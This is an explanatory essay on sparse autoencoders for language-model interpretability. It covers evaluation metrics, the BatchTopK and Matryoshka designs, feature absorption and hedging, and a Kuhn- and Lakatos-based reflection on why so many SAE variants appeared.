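OpenAI trained a 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Its "loss recovered" score was 98.2%, but Gao and colleagues reported this only in a footnote because a zeroed residual stream is an easy baseline to beat. They preferred to measure the loss in terms of pretraining compute. With the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted as well as a language model would with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

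Both figures can be true of the same SAE, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that zeroing the activations adds 17 to the prediction loss, about what it added at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, and that inserting the SAE adds 0.3. The SAE then recovers 1 − 0.3/17, or 98.2%, of the loss. But if training a model with a tenth of the compute also adds 0.3, inserting the SAE does as much damage as cutting the training compute by 90%.

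Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argued that nearly all SAE papers hid this damage by reporting loss on a linear scale. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last small improvements take most of a language model's training compute. Bushnaq knew of no reported SAE that did better than OpenAI's 10%, and guessed that most would score between 1% and 10%. These figures are for one SAE at one layer. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several SAEs, and their errors may add up.

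The compute measure is harder to use than loss recovered. It requires knowing how loss depends on compute for smaller models of the same family, which OpenAI knew for GPT-4 but most outside researchers don't know for the models they study. It also can't fairly compare SAEs at different sites, since replacing the output of one attention layer does much less harm than replacing the whole residual stream. And an SAE might be useful for some purposes even if it misses a lot. Still, Bushnaq seems right that a reader who sees only "98.2%" will badly underestimate the error. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the public announcement of the work, lists the tenfold loss of compute as a limitation and adds that a full map of a frontier model's concepts may need billions or trillions of features.

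### Measures beyond reconstruction

Gao and colleagues also explained why better reconstruction at a given sparsity can't be the final goal. An infinitely wide SAE with K = 1 could have a latent for every possible direction, so it could reconstruct every activation perfectly and reveal nothing about the network. They therefore tried several other measures of SAE quality, mostly on GPT-2 Small.

One test checks for features that a good SAE should contain. The team collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, covering subjects such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a text, and looked for the single latent that best predicted each label. TopK SAEs generally did better than ReLU SAEs, and both did much better than individual coordinates of the residual stream. The team acknowledged that this test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

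Gao and colleagues also measured how well simple explanations predict when latents are active. Existing automated methods could give high scores to explanations that were too broad, such as one that covers every "stop" for a latent that is active only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". They therefore measured both recall, the share of a latent's activity that the explanation predicts, and precision, the share of the explanation's predictions that are correct. To limit computation, they used explanations made of short token patterns with wildcards. TopK SAEs had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU SAEs and slightly lower precision. Patterns this simple can't describe latents that respond to anything abstract, so the result mostly applies to latents that respond to specific wording.

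The team also switched off latents one at a time and measured how widely the effects spread across the model's predictions for the current token and later ones, on the assumption that a real feature should affect only a few things. The typical effect was as widely spread as an equal change to 10% to 14% of the predictions, compared with 60% for switching off a coordinate of the residual stream.

Wider SAEs generally did better on all of these measures. Researchers can set K exactly, but the best value depended on the measure. Raising K made latents harder to explain with token patterns but improved the classification and switching-off results, until K got close to the model's 768 dimensions and many latents were active most of the time.

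### BatchTopK

A TopK SAE uses K latents for every token, however much or little there is to represent. Gao and colleagues called this "likely suboptimal" and suggested fixing only the average. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, did so with a small change. Training processes tokens in batches, and BatchTopK keeps the largest K × (batch size) latents across the whole batch. For a batch of two tokens and K = 2, it keeps the four largest values:

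| | Latents before selection | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 5, 4, 3, 1 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Token 2 | 2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 2, 0.5 | 2 |

Both methods keep two latents per token on average. If the decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and all eight latents together would give a perfect reconstruction, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped values. This error is 1.30 for BatchTopK and 10.05 for TopK, of which 9 comes from dropping the latent with value 3.

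Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on the residual streams of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, with K at 16, 32 and 64. It gave better reconstructions than TopK on both models. On GPT-2 Small, it also gave better reconstructions than JumpReLU and did less damage to the model's predictions. On Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed better than JumpReLU at every K but did less damage to predictions only at K = 16.

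With BatchTopK, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. The marker at the start of each text, which carries almost no information, had very few. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test whether the latents were interpretable, but they expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the two designs are so similar.

They also presented direct control of L0 as an advantage over JumpReLU. This is true of the basic JumpReLU loss, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already described the kind of target-L0 penalty that Gemma Scope 2 later used. JumpReLU SAEs trained toward a target L0 can still miss it, whereas TopK and BatchTopK set L0 directly. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added random noise to the latents before selection, and its JumpReLU SAEs with a target of 256 ended up at 122 and 203 under the heaviest noise.

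### Nearly the same function

Selecting across a batch is awkward after training, because a token's active latents would depend on the other tokens in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replaced the selection with a fixed threshold θ. To set θ, they took the smallest value that BatchTopK kept in each batch (2 in the example above) and averaged these values over many batches.

A trained BatchTopK SAE is therefore a JumpReLU SAE with one θ for all latents. In the example, a threshold of 1.5 keeps the same four values as BatchTopK. TopK also amounts to applying a threshold, as Gao and colleagues had noticed, but it needs a different one for each token. In the example, that threshold is between 3 and 4 for the first token and between 0.2 and 0.5 for the second.

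| SAE | Thresholds | What sets them |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | One for each token | The token's K largest latents |
| BatchTopK, after training | One for all tokens and latents | An average over batches |
| JumpReLU | One for each latent | Gradient descent |

A Gated SAE with shared weights is also equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE, so Google DeepMind's work on shrinkage and OpenAI's work on setting L0 directly led to nearly the same function. *AbsTopK* (2025) formalizes the similarity by deriving the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders as single steps of one standard optimization algorithm, each with a different sparsity penalty.

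Giving a trained TopK SAE one fixed threshold can have little effect on how well it reconstructs its input. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025), doing so lowered explained variance only from 0.858 to 0.851. BatchTopK with a fixed threshold is still used, for example in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

The value of K matters more. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) trained BatchTopK SAEs on artificial activations made from 50 known features, with 11 present on average. The SAE learned the features exactly with K = 11, but with K = 5 every latent added in features that tended to occur together and subtracted ones that tended not to. This mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, when also limited to five active latents on average, had an error of 4.88. Choosing between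 them by squared error at that L0 would therefore select the wrong dictionary.

Nobody knows the right K for real language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B did best on labelled classification tasks at an L0 of around 200, whereas many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. At an L0 well above 200, JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on the Gemma model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that BatchTopK's single shared threshold is too low for some latents and too high for others at that L0, which JumpReLU can correct by adjusting each latent's threshold separately.

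## What do Matryoshka autoencoders change about large dictionaries?

Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs differ mainly in how they determine which latents are active. In all of them, a larger dictionary improves reconstruction, but it also makes some general latents more likely to split into specific ones or develop gaps. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to address this problem, though their reconstruction is slightly worse.

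### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when a general latent in a narrow SAE is replaced by several specific ones in a wider SAE. A narrow SAE may have one latent for punctuation marks, while a wider one has separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. This isn't always a problem. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to find, and some researchers may want the distinction.

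Feature absorption is harder to notice. The general latent remains in the dictionary but fails to activate on some inputs where it should, because a more specific latent's direction already includes the general feature. For example, a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" may activate on most words that start with S but not on "short". Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the examples that activate it most, and those examples would not reveal the missing cases.

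Chanin and colleagues studied absorption with a spelling task, where the right answer is known for every word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at the new word. For each letter they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations, then found the Gemma Scope latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. No SAE's latents did as well as the probes. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words. In SAEs with a high L0, they missed fewer words but were more often active on the wrong ones.

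The "short" example comes from a real SAE at layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its "starts with S" latent was a fairly good classifier, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). On "short", that latent did not activate, but a latent for the word "short" did. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the "starts with S" latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

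Switching off the "short" latent hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. When the probe's direction was first removed from the latent, switching it off made almost no difference. The "short" latent therefore carried the information that the word starts with S.

The team measured how common this is with the absorption rate, which is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. A word counts as absorbed only if none of the main latents for its letter activate and a single other latent, pointing at least slightly in the probe's direction, clearly has the largest effect on the spelling. This probably undercounts absorption, since it ignores cases where the main latent is only weakened or where several latents together take its place. The team still found absorption in every SAE they tested,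 including hundreds from Gemma Scope and their own ReLU and TopK SAEs for smaller models. Rates varied a lot between letters and were higher in wider and sparser SAEs.

### Why training rewards absorption

Suppose a network has a feature for "animal" and a feature for "cat", with perpendicular directions a and c of length 1. The activation is a for a token about a dog and a + c for a token about a cat. An SAE could learn one latent for each feature. It could also learn an "animal" latent that ignores cats and a "cat" latent that points halfway between a and c:

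| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Latents on a dog token | animal = 1 | animal = 1 |
| Latents on a cat token | animal = 1, cat = 1 | cat = 1.41 |
| Active latents on a cat token | 2 | 1 |
| L1 norm on a cat token | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The dictionary reconstructs every token perfectly with or without absorption, but absorption uses one fewer latent on each cat token. The encoder can easily do this by computing the animal latent as the activation's dot product with a − c, which is 1 on a dog token and 0 on a cat token.

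Training can reach the absorbed solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues proved this by letting δ, a number from 0 to 1, stand for how much of the animal direction the cat latent has absorbed. On a cat token, the animal latent has the value 1 − δ. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the L1 norm falls as δ rises, so gradient descent can continue to full absorption. Their proof lets the cat latent's decoder column grow longer without penalty. If all columns are fixed at length 1, the L1 norm on a cat token is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41.

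Dropping the L1 penalty doesn't prevent absorption. A JumpReLU SAE's loss falls by λ for every latent it leaves off, and a TopK or BatchTopK SAE can use the freed slot for another latent that lowers the reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues saw clear absorption when they trained a BatchTopK SAE on artificial data with one parent and one child feature.

They also trained ReLU SAEs on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four exactly. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), absorption appeared. Absorption was only partial if the parent's strength varied or if the child sometimes occurred without the parent. In one case where the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent's value dropped to 0.67 when both were present.

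These activations were sparse sums of feature directions by construction, so absorption is evidence against the assumption that training for sparsity and reconstruction finds the features. Absorption requires only that features form a hierarchy, as many features of language do. A wider SAE has room for more specific latents, each of which can take over some of the cases where a general latent should fire.

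### The Matryoshka loss

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) proposed training several dictionaries at once, nested like Russian dolls. The idea comes from an earlier method for training embeddings that remain useful when cut short. Nabeshima and the other researchers first developed these autoencoders separately, and published their versions under the same name within about a week of each other.

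The latents have a fixed order, and the researcher chooses a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, where mₙ is the full width. The first m₁ latents must reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and so must the first m₂, and so on:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents. The full loss also has the usual auxiliary term for dead latents. With one level, this is an ordinary SAE. In the main experiments, BatchTopK selects the active latents once from the whole dictionary, and level i uses those among the first mᵢ.

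In the animal example, suppose that the inner level contains only the animal latent, and the full dictionary contains both. The errors on a cat token are:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Inner level | 1 | 2 |
| Full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 2 |

The inner level cannot represent "cat", so even with separate latents it misses c, for a squared error of 1. If the animal latent is inactive, the inner level outputs nothing and misses both a and c, for an error of 2. An inactive animal latent added nothing to the loss in the ordinary SAE, but here it adds 1 on every cat token. Absorption now lowers the total loss only if the freed place reduces the loss elsewhere by more than that.

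This protection depends on the parent being in a smaller level than the child. Training encourages this order, because early latents contribute to every reconstruction and so tend to represent common, general features. But if the animal and cat latents are both in the innermost level, every level contains both, and the loss does nothing to stop one from absorbing the other.

### Less absorption, worse reconstruction

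Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with inner levels of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. They compared them with six other designs, including BatchTopK SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
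| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The five levels also made training take about 50% longer. Some loss of explained variance is expected, because an SAE that keeps its animal latent active on cats uses two latents where another SAE uses one, leaving fewer for everything else at the same L0. The damage to the language model's predictions was about the same as for other designs at higher L0s.

The Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK papers all presented better fidelity at a given L0 as their main result. A Matryoshka SAE does worse than BatchTopK by that standard. Its advantage is in which latents it learns, so the case for it depends on other tests.

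Some of these tests go beyond spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, active on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent was not active on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a "Lily" latent and kept the general one intact. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs were clearly better than the other designs at isolating a concept, so that switching off a few latents removed it without disturbing others. They also beat BatchTopK SAEs when a single latent had to classify a text, although *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, an earlier post on the BatchTopK version of Matryoshka SAEs, had reported mixed results on that kind of test. Matryoshka and BatchTopK latents were about equally easy for a language model to explain.

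When Bussmann and colleagues widened their SAEs from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that SAEBench also found Matryoshka SAEs to be an exception to this decline on absorption.

The results were less encouraging for models trained only on chess or Othello, where the state of the board provides known features to look for. Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other designs at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues gave these results little weight, partly because the chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 is large by comparison. That may explain the decline at high L0, but not the lack of an advantage at low L0. Perhaps board features are less hierarchical than language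 features.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested the designs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Matryoshka SAEs had the decoder directions closest to the true feature directions and the latents that best detected when a feature was present, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. This is good evidence that worse reconstruction can go with better latents, but weaker evidence about language models, because about two thirds of the artificial features belonged to hierarchies, which the Matryoshka loss was designed for.

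Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 SAEs combine JumpReLU with a Matryoshka loss, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

### Feature hedging

The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect narrow SAEs, which have their own problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that when an SAE has too few latents for all the features, its latents take on parts of the features left out.

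The animal example shows why. Suppose the SAE has only one latent, 20% of animal tokens are about cats, and the latent's value is the dot product of the activation with the latent's direction. If the latent points along a, it reconstructs other animals perfectly and has an error of 1 on cats, for an average of 0.20. If it tilts towards c by an angle t, the error becomes sin²t on other animals and 1 − sin 2t on cats. The average is lowest at about 13 degrees, where these errors are about 0.05 and 0.55 and the average is 0.15. The best single latent is therefore a mixture, with about a quarter as much "cat" in it as "animal". Chanin and colleagues got nearly the same proportion when they trained a one-latent SAE on data of this kind. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't remove the mixing, because the mixed latent is active on exactly the same tokens as the pure one.

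Correlation between features is enough to cause hedging, even without a hierarchy. When two features tended not to occur together and only one had a latent, that latent included a negative amount of the other feature. This lowers the error because the decoder's bias already adds a little of the other feature to every reconstruction, and the latent can subtract some of it where that feature is unlikely. When the SAE had a latent for each feature, it learned both correctly despite the correlation.

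| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the animal latent | It falls silent on cats | It takes on part of the cat direction |
| Which part of training rewards it | Sparsity | Reconstruction |
| What it requires | A hierarchy of features | Any correlation between features |
| Where it is worse | Wide SAEs | Narrow SAEs |

To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had mixed in the directions of missing features, they should lose those directions once the features have their own latents. They measured how much the old decoder directions changed along the new ones, compared with a copy trained for just as long without the additions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. In a separate case, they added a single latent,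 which came to represent style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

Hedging is a problem for the inner levels of Matryoshka SAEs. The smallest level in the main Matryoshka experiment had 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging is severe. A level this small can also supply most of the active latents. In another of Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs, the innermost 2,304 of 36,864 latents supplied about 22 of the 32 active on an average token.

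Chanin and colleagues concluded that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, and they tried to balance the two by weighting each level's error. Absorption subtracts some of the cat direction from the animal latent's encoder, while hedging adds some, so in the right proportion the two might cancel out. In an artificial example with three equally common child features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave almost perfect latents. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them.

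On Gemma 2 2B, giving each level about 75% of the weight of the next larger one produced the best results on most tests. These SAEs did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs at classification and at one of two concept-removal tests, and their absorption stayed low. On the other concept-removal test, putting more weight on the inner levels worked better, which the team couldn't explain. Bussmann and colleagues had tried weighting each level by the number of latents it adds. This reduced the damage to predictions to about that of BatchTopK but increased absorption.

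### Too few active latents

Features can also mix in a dictionary with room for all of them if too few latents are active at once. This happened in the 50-feature test from *Sparse but Wrong*, which allowed 5 active latents where 11 were needed. A much smaller shortfall was enough to cause mixing in a simpler test with five perpendicular features. On average, two features were present at once, and one feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started the SAE at the correct solution but allowed an average of only 1.8 active latents. Training moved the SAE away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the feature correlated with them all.

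Setting L0 too low does more harm than setting it too high. In the 50-feature test, many latents were still correct when L0 was too high, but every latent was affected when it was too low. The damage is also hard to undo. An SAE that started with 2 active latents and rose to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end, while one that started with too many and gradually came down to 11 learned the correct features.

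For real language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proposed an indirect check. Latents that mix the same features have similar decoder directions, so the average similarity between pairs of directions should be lowest near the right L0. This worked on the artificial data. The curve also had a clear minimum for an SAE on Llama 3.2 1B, but it was nearly flat over a wide range for one on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B. The check is therefore better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one.

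For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the check and the classification tests both indicated that L0 should be around 200. Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs on the same layer at an L0 of 40. If this estimate is right, both SAEs in their comparison had far too few active latents, and the Matryoshka SAE's latents could be mixing correlated features even with an absorption rate of 0.05.

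## Why did so many variants appear, and were they normal science in Kuhn's sense?

Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs are only the best-known designs. When Karvonen and colleagues announced SAEBench, they listed nine variants, not counting Matryoshka SAEs, and more have appeared since. Variants multiplied partly because a new one took little compute to train and was easy to score. Much of the field also took the basic idea of SAEs as given and worked on its faults, which is roughly what the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science.

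### Six more variants

Glen Taggart's *ProLU* (2024) and the p-annealing method in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) were both meant to avoid the faults of the original ReLU and L1 design. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, aimed to reduce the compute needed to train very wide SAEs. Feature Choice SAEs, from *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), let the number of active latents vary between tokens. Anton Korznikov, Andrey Galichin and colleagues published OrtSAE in 2025, before their *Sanity Checks* paper. In June 2026, Anthropic described turn-averaged SAEs, which summarize a whole message instead of a single token.

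| Variant | Defect | Change | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProLU | Latents don't grow in proportion to the activation | A cut-off that leaves larger values unchanged | Reconstruction at a given sparsity |
| P-anneal | The L1 norm is a poor stand-in for L0 | The penalty starts as L1 and moves towards L0 during training | Fidelity at a given L0, and recovery of known chess and Othello features |
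| Switch | Wide SAEs cost too much to train | A router sends each activation to one of several small SAEs | Reconstruction at a given L0 and compute budget |
| Feature Choice | TopK gives every token the same number of latents | A limit on how many tokens each latent can be active on | Reconstruction at a given sparsity, and fewer dead latents |
| OrtSAE | Absorption, and latents that merge separate features | A penalty on decoder directions that are too similar | Rates of absorption and merging, and practical tests |
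| Turn-averaged | Too many active latents to read, many of them about wording | Training on the average activation of a whole turn | A language model's judgement of the latents |

ProLU shows how closely some of these projects overlapped. In an ordinary SAE, a latent with a bias of −1 turns a reading of 3 into 2. If the activation doubles, the reading becomes 6 and the latent becomes 5, although 4 would be in proportion. ProLU uses the bias b only to decide whether the latent is active. If m is the reading before the bias,

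latent = m if m > 0 and m + b > 0, otherwise 0

With b = −1, ProLU leaves readings of 3 and 6 unchanged. For any negative b, it is the JumpReLU function with a threshold of −b. Taggart posted it on 23 April 2024, two days before Rajamanoharan and colleagues posted their Gated SAE and three months before Google DeepMind's paper on JumpReLU SAEs. Jeff Wu of OpenAI, commenting as wuthejeff, told Taggart that OpenAI had been working on "very similar things concurrently". *ProLU* also cites a very similar function from a paper on autoencoders a decade earlier. TopK's fixed budget was also changed in the same way more than once. The Mutual Choice SAE, published alongside Feature Choice, shares one budget across all the tokens and latents in a batch, as BatchTopK does.

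Switch SAEs show how much a result can depend on what the experimenters hold fixed. Mudide and colleagues compared them with TopK, Gated and ReLU SAEs of 24,576 latents on GPT-2 Small. When every design used the same compute per activation, a Switch SAE could have two to eight times as many latents, and it beat all three. When every design had the same number of latents, it reconstructed less well than TopK, though mostly better than Gated and ReLU. Part of the reason is that a Switch SAE sends each activation to only one of its small SAEs, so several of them have to learn the same feature, and 5% to 10% of the latents had a near copy elsewhere in the dictionary.

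Turn-averaged SAEs differ most from the original because they do not explain individual tokens. For a message of 500 tokens, an SAE with an L0 of 50 produces 25,000 latent activations to read, while a turn-averaged SAE with the same L0 produces 50. In one example, a model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 is 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about digits and arithmetic, but the strongest turn-averaged latent was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a message 77% of the time. However, it picked the right message out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents, compared with 95% with per-token latents. Anthropic asked readers to treat these results as preliminary.

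### What made variants easy to produce

Most of these projects use the same kind of plot, with L0 on one axis and some measure of fidelity on the other. A new design counts as an improvement if its curve shows better fidelity at the same L0. Engineers call this a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on the other. Mudide and colleagues focused on sparsity, error and interpretability because these were the most common measures in earlier papers. Using a standard plot makes a paper easy to organise, because a researcher knows which baselines to train and what a good result looks like. There is also nearly always some room to improve on the best curve.

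Software made new variants even easier to build. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* took its baseline training method from the open-source library dictionary_learning. With the data pipeline and a standard SAE already written, a researcher can often make a new variant by changing the activation function or adding a term to the loss. P-annealing could be added to an existing design, and the study trained two designs with and without it.

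Trying out an idea for a new SAE doesn't take a large company, as building something like Gemma Scope does, because the experiments can be small. Mudide and colleagues trained on about 820 million tokens of GPT-2 Small activations, roughly a fiftieth of what OpenAI used for its GPT-4 SAE. Comparisons are still done at this scale. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) compares eight types of dictionary for a model that plays Othello, using a grid of 516 saved checkpoints, and the dictionaries made for the study were trained on only 300 million tokens each.

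The lack of ground truth is probably the main reason so many variants appeared. If researchers had a complete list of the features in one layer of GPT-2, they could score each SAE by the share it recovered. They might have stopped searching if one design recovered 95%, or looked for another method if every design recovered 20%. Without such a list, they can use the plot to rank SAEs against each other but not to measure how far any of them is from the goal. So they can keep publishing small gains, and no result would establish when they should stop.

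### Kuhn's account of normal science

Kuhn argues in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists spend most of their time extending a framework, or paradigm, that they don't question. In its narrow sense, a paradigm is an exemplar, a past success that researchers use as a model for their own work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and sets the standard for judging solutions. *Towards Monosemanticity* and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues fit this description well. They left problems such as dead latents, gave later researchers a small network and a loss function to modify, and made fidelity, sparsity and readable latents the criteria for success.

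In the chapter *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, Kuhn chose the word "puzzle" because a puzzle has a solution. Curing cancer may not be a puzzle in this sense, however important it is, because there may be no cure to find. A jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes isn't one either. Researchers who ask how to train an SAE so that its latents match the network's features are assuming that activations really are sparse sums of feature directions. If they aren't, a better loss function won't solve the problem.

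While scientists take a framework for granted, a failure to solve a puzzle "discredits only the scientist and not the theory", as Kuhn put it in *The Response to Crisis*. SAE researchers similarly blamed problems on particular designs: shrinkage on the L1 penalty, wasted slots on a fixed K, and gaps in general latents on a loss that treats all latents alike. They had evidence for each diagnosis, and this approach can be sensible. For sixty years, Newton's theory seemed to predict only half of the observed motion of the moon's perigee (the point in its orbit closest to Earth). A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mathematics had been wrong and the law could stay as it was.

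Kuhn also thought that nearly every puzzle could be seen from another viewpoint as evidence against the framework. The chemist Joseph Priestley saw certain experiments as successes for the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier saw the same experiments as evidence against it. Researchers can likewise accept all the measurements of absorption and still read them either way. Bussmann and colleagues treated absorption as a fault that a better loss could reduce, but it is also evidence against the assumption that training finds the features.

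An anomaly is an observation that the framework gave scientists no reason to expect. When important anomalies resist solution for long enough, scientists lose confidence in the framework and a crisis begins. Kuhn's chapters on anomaly and crisis, starting with *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, describe two warning signs that seem to fit SAEs. The first is that correcting an error in one place tends to produce another elsewhere, as astronomers found when they adjusted Ptolemy's system of circles. Matryoshka SAEs are a small example, because they reduce absorption but increase hedging. The second sign is a growing number of versions. Kuhn wrote that by the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory as there were chemists studying gases.

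The number of SAE variants is weaker evidence of a crisis than it looks. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2017), in *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791*, date the rapid growth of late phlogiston theories mainly from 1784, seven years after Lavoisier began to publish the oxygen theory. Many of those versions may therefore have been responses to a rival theory rather than signs that a new theory was needed. SAE variants also lack the disagreement Kuhn described, in which scientists in a crisis stop agreeing on what their framework is. The teams that built Gated, ProLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs agreed on the framework so closely that they arrived at nearly the same function.

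The variants of 2024 look like normal science, with one large exception. Kuhn required a puzzle to have rules for what counts as a solution. In his example, someone who builds an instrument to measure the wavelength of light must use optical theory to show that the numbers it assigns to spectral lines are wavelengths. Otherwise, colleagues may conclude that the builder has measured nothing. SAE researchers could show that a design produced sparse latents and accurate reconstructions, but they had no comparable theory to show that the latents found in a real language model were the model's features. Tests on artificial data and board games partly fill this gap, because the researcher knows at least some of the right answers, but most variants were judged on sparsity and reconstruction.

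### Popper's objection and Lakatos's distinction

Kuhn regarded normal science as the ordinary condition of a healthy field. The philosopher Karl Popper agreed that it existed but thought it dangerous. In an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he called Kuhn's normal scientist "a person one ought to be sorry for", someone who has learned a technique without asking for the reasons behind it and doesn't challenge the ruling theory. Popper thought that science depends on people trying to refute their own theories, and he doubted that many important scientists had ever been normal in Kuhn's sense.

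Popper's worry applies to a field where a paper can succeed by improving a standard measure, but it fits the researchers less well, because several of the teams openly doubted their own assumptions or measures. Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the Gated SAE paper, also helped build SAEBench, whose premise was that the usual measures were inadequate. In the same collection, the historian L. Pearce Williams pointed out that Michael Faraday's published papers on electricity look like a perfect case of puzzle-solving, but his diary and letters show that he was testing basic ideas about matter and force. Papers on SAE variants are similarly limited evidence of what their authors believed.

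Lakatos offered a more useful way to judge a series of modifications. He divided a research programme into a hard core of claims that scientists protect and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they change when a prediction fails, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*. For SAEs, the hard core is roughly the three assumptions, and the belt includes the activation function, the penalty, the width and the number of active latents.

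Lakatos accepted changes to the belt. He called a programme progressive if each new version predicted something that earlier knowledge made unlikely and some of those predictions came true, and degenerating if its new versions only accommodated failures already known. Finding a second white swan after the first isn't progress in this sense, and the same could be said of finding another readable latent with another type of SAE.

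The diagnosis behind an SAE variant can make predictions, although the variant itself isn't a theory and predicts nothing. For example, Chanin and colleagues' account of hedging correctly predicted how a narrow SAE's existing latents would change when new ones were added. Lakatos would have counted that in the programme's favour, although the prediction was about SAEs. A progressive programme in the fuller sense would also use SAEs to predict surprising facts about language models.

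He also distinguished patching a theory from proposing a rival to it. In his view, scientists don't abandon a theory, however many anomalies it has, until they have a better one, and science advances faster when rival theories multiply. By this standard, ten variants that share three assumptions are less valuable than two methods based on different assumptions about what a network is made of.

### Does interpretability have a paradigm?

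Interpretability researchers were using Kuhn's vocabulary before SAEs became popular. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) called interpretability pre-paradigmatic because researchers didn't agree on what they were studying, which methods to use or how to judge results. It proposed features, and the circuits that connect them, as objects the field could study.

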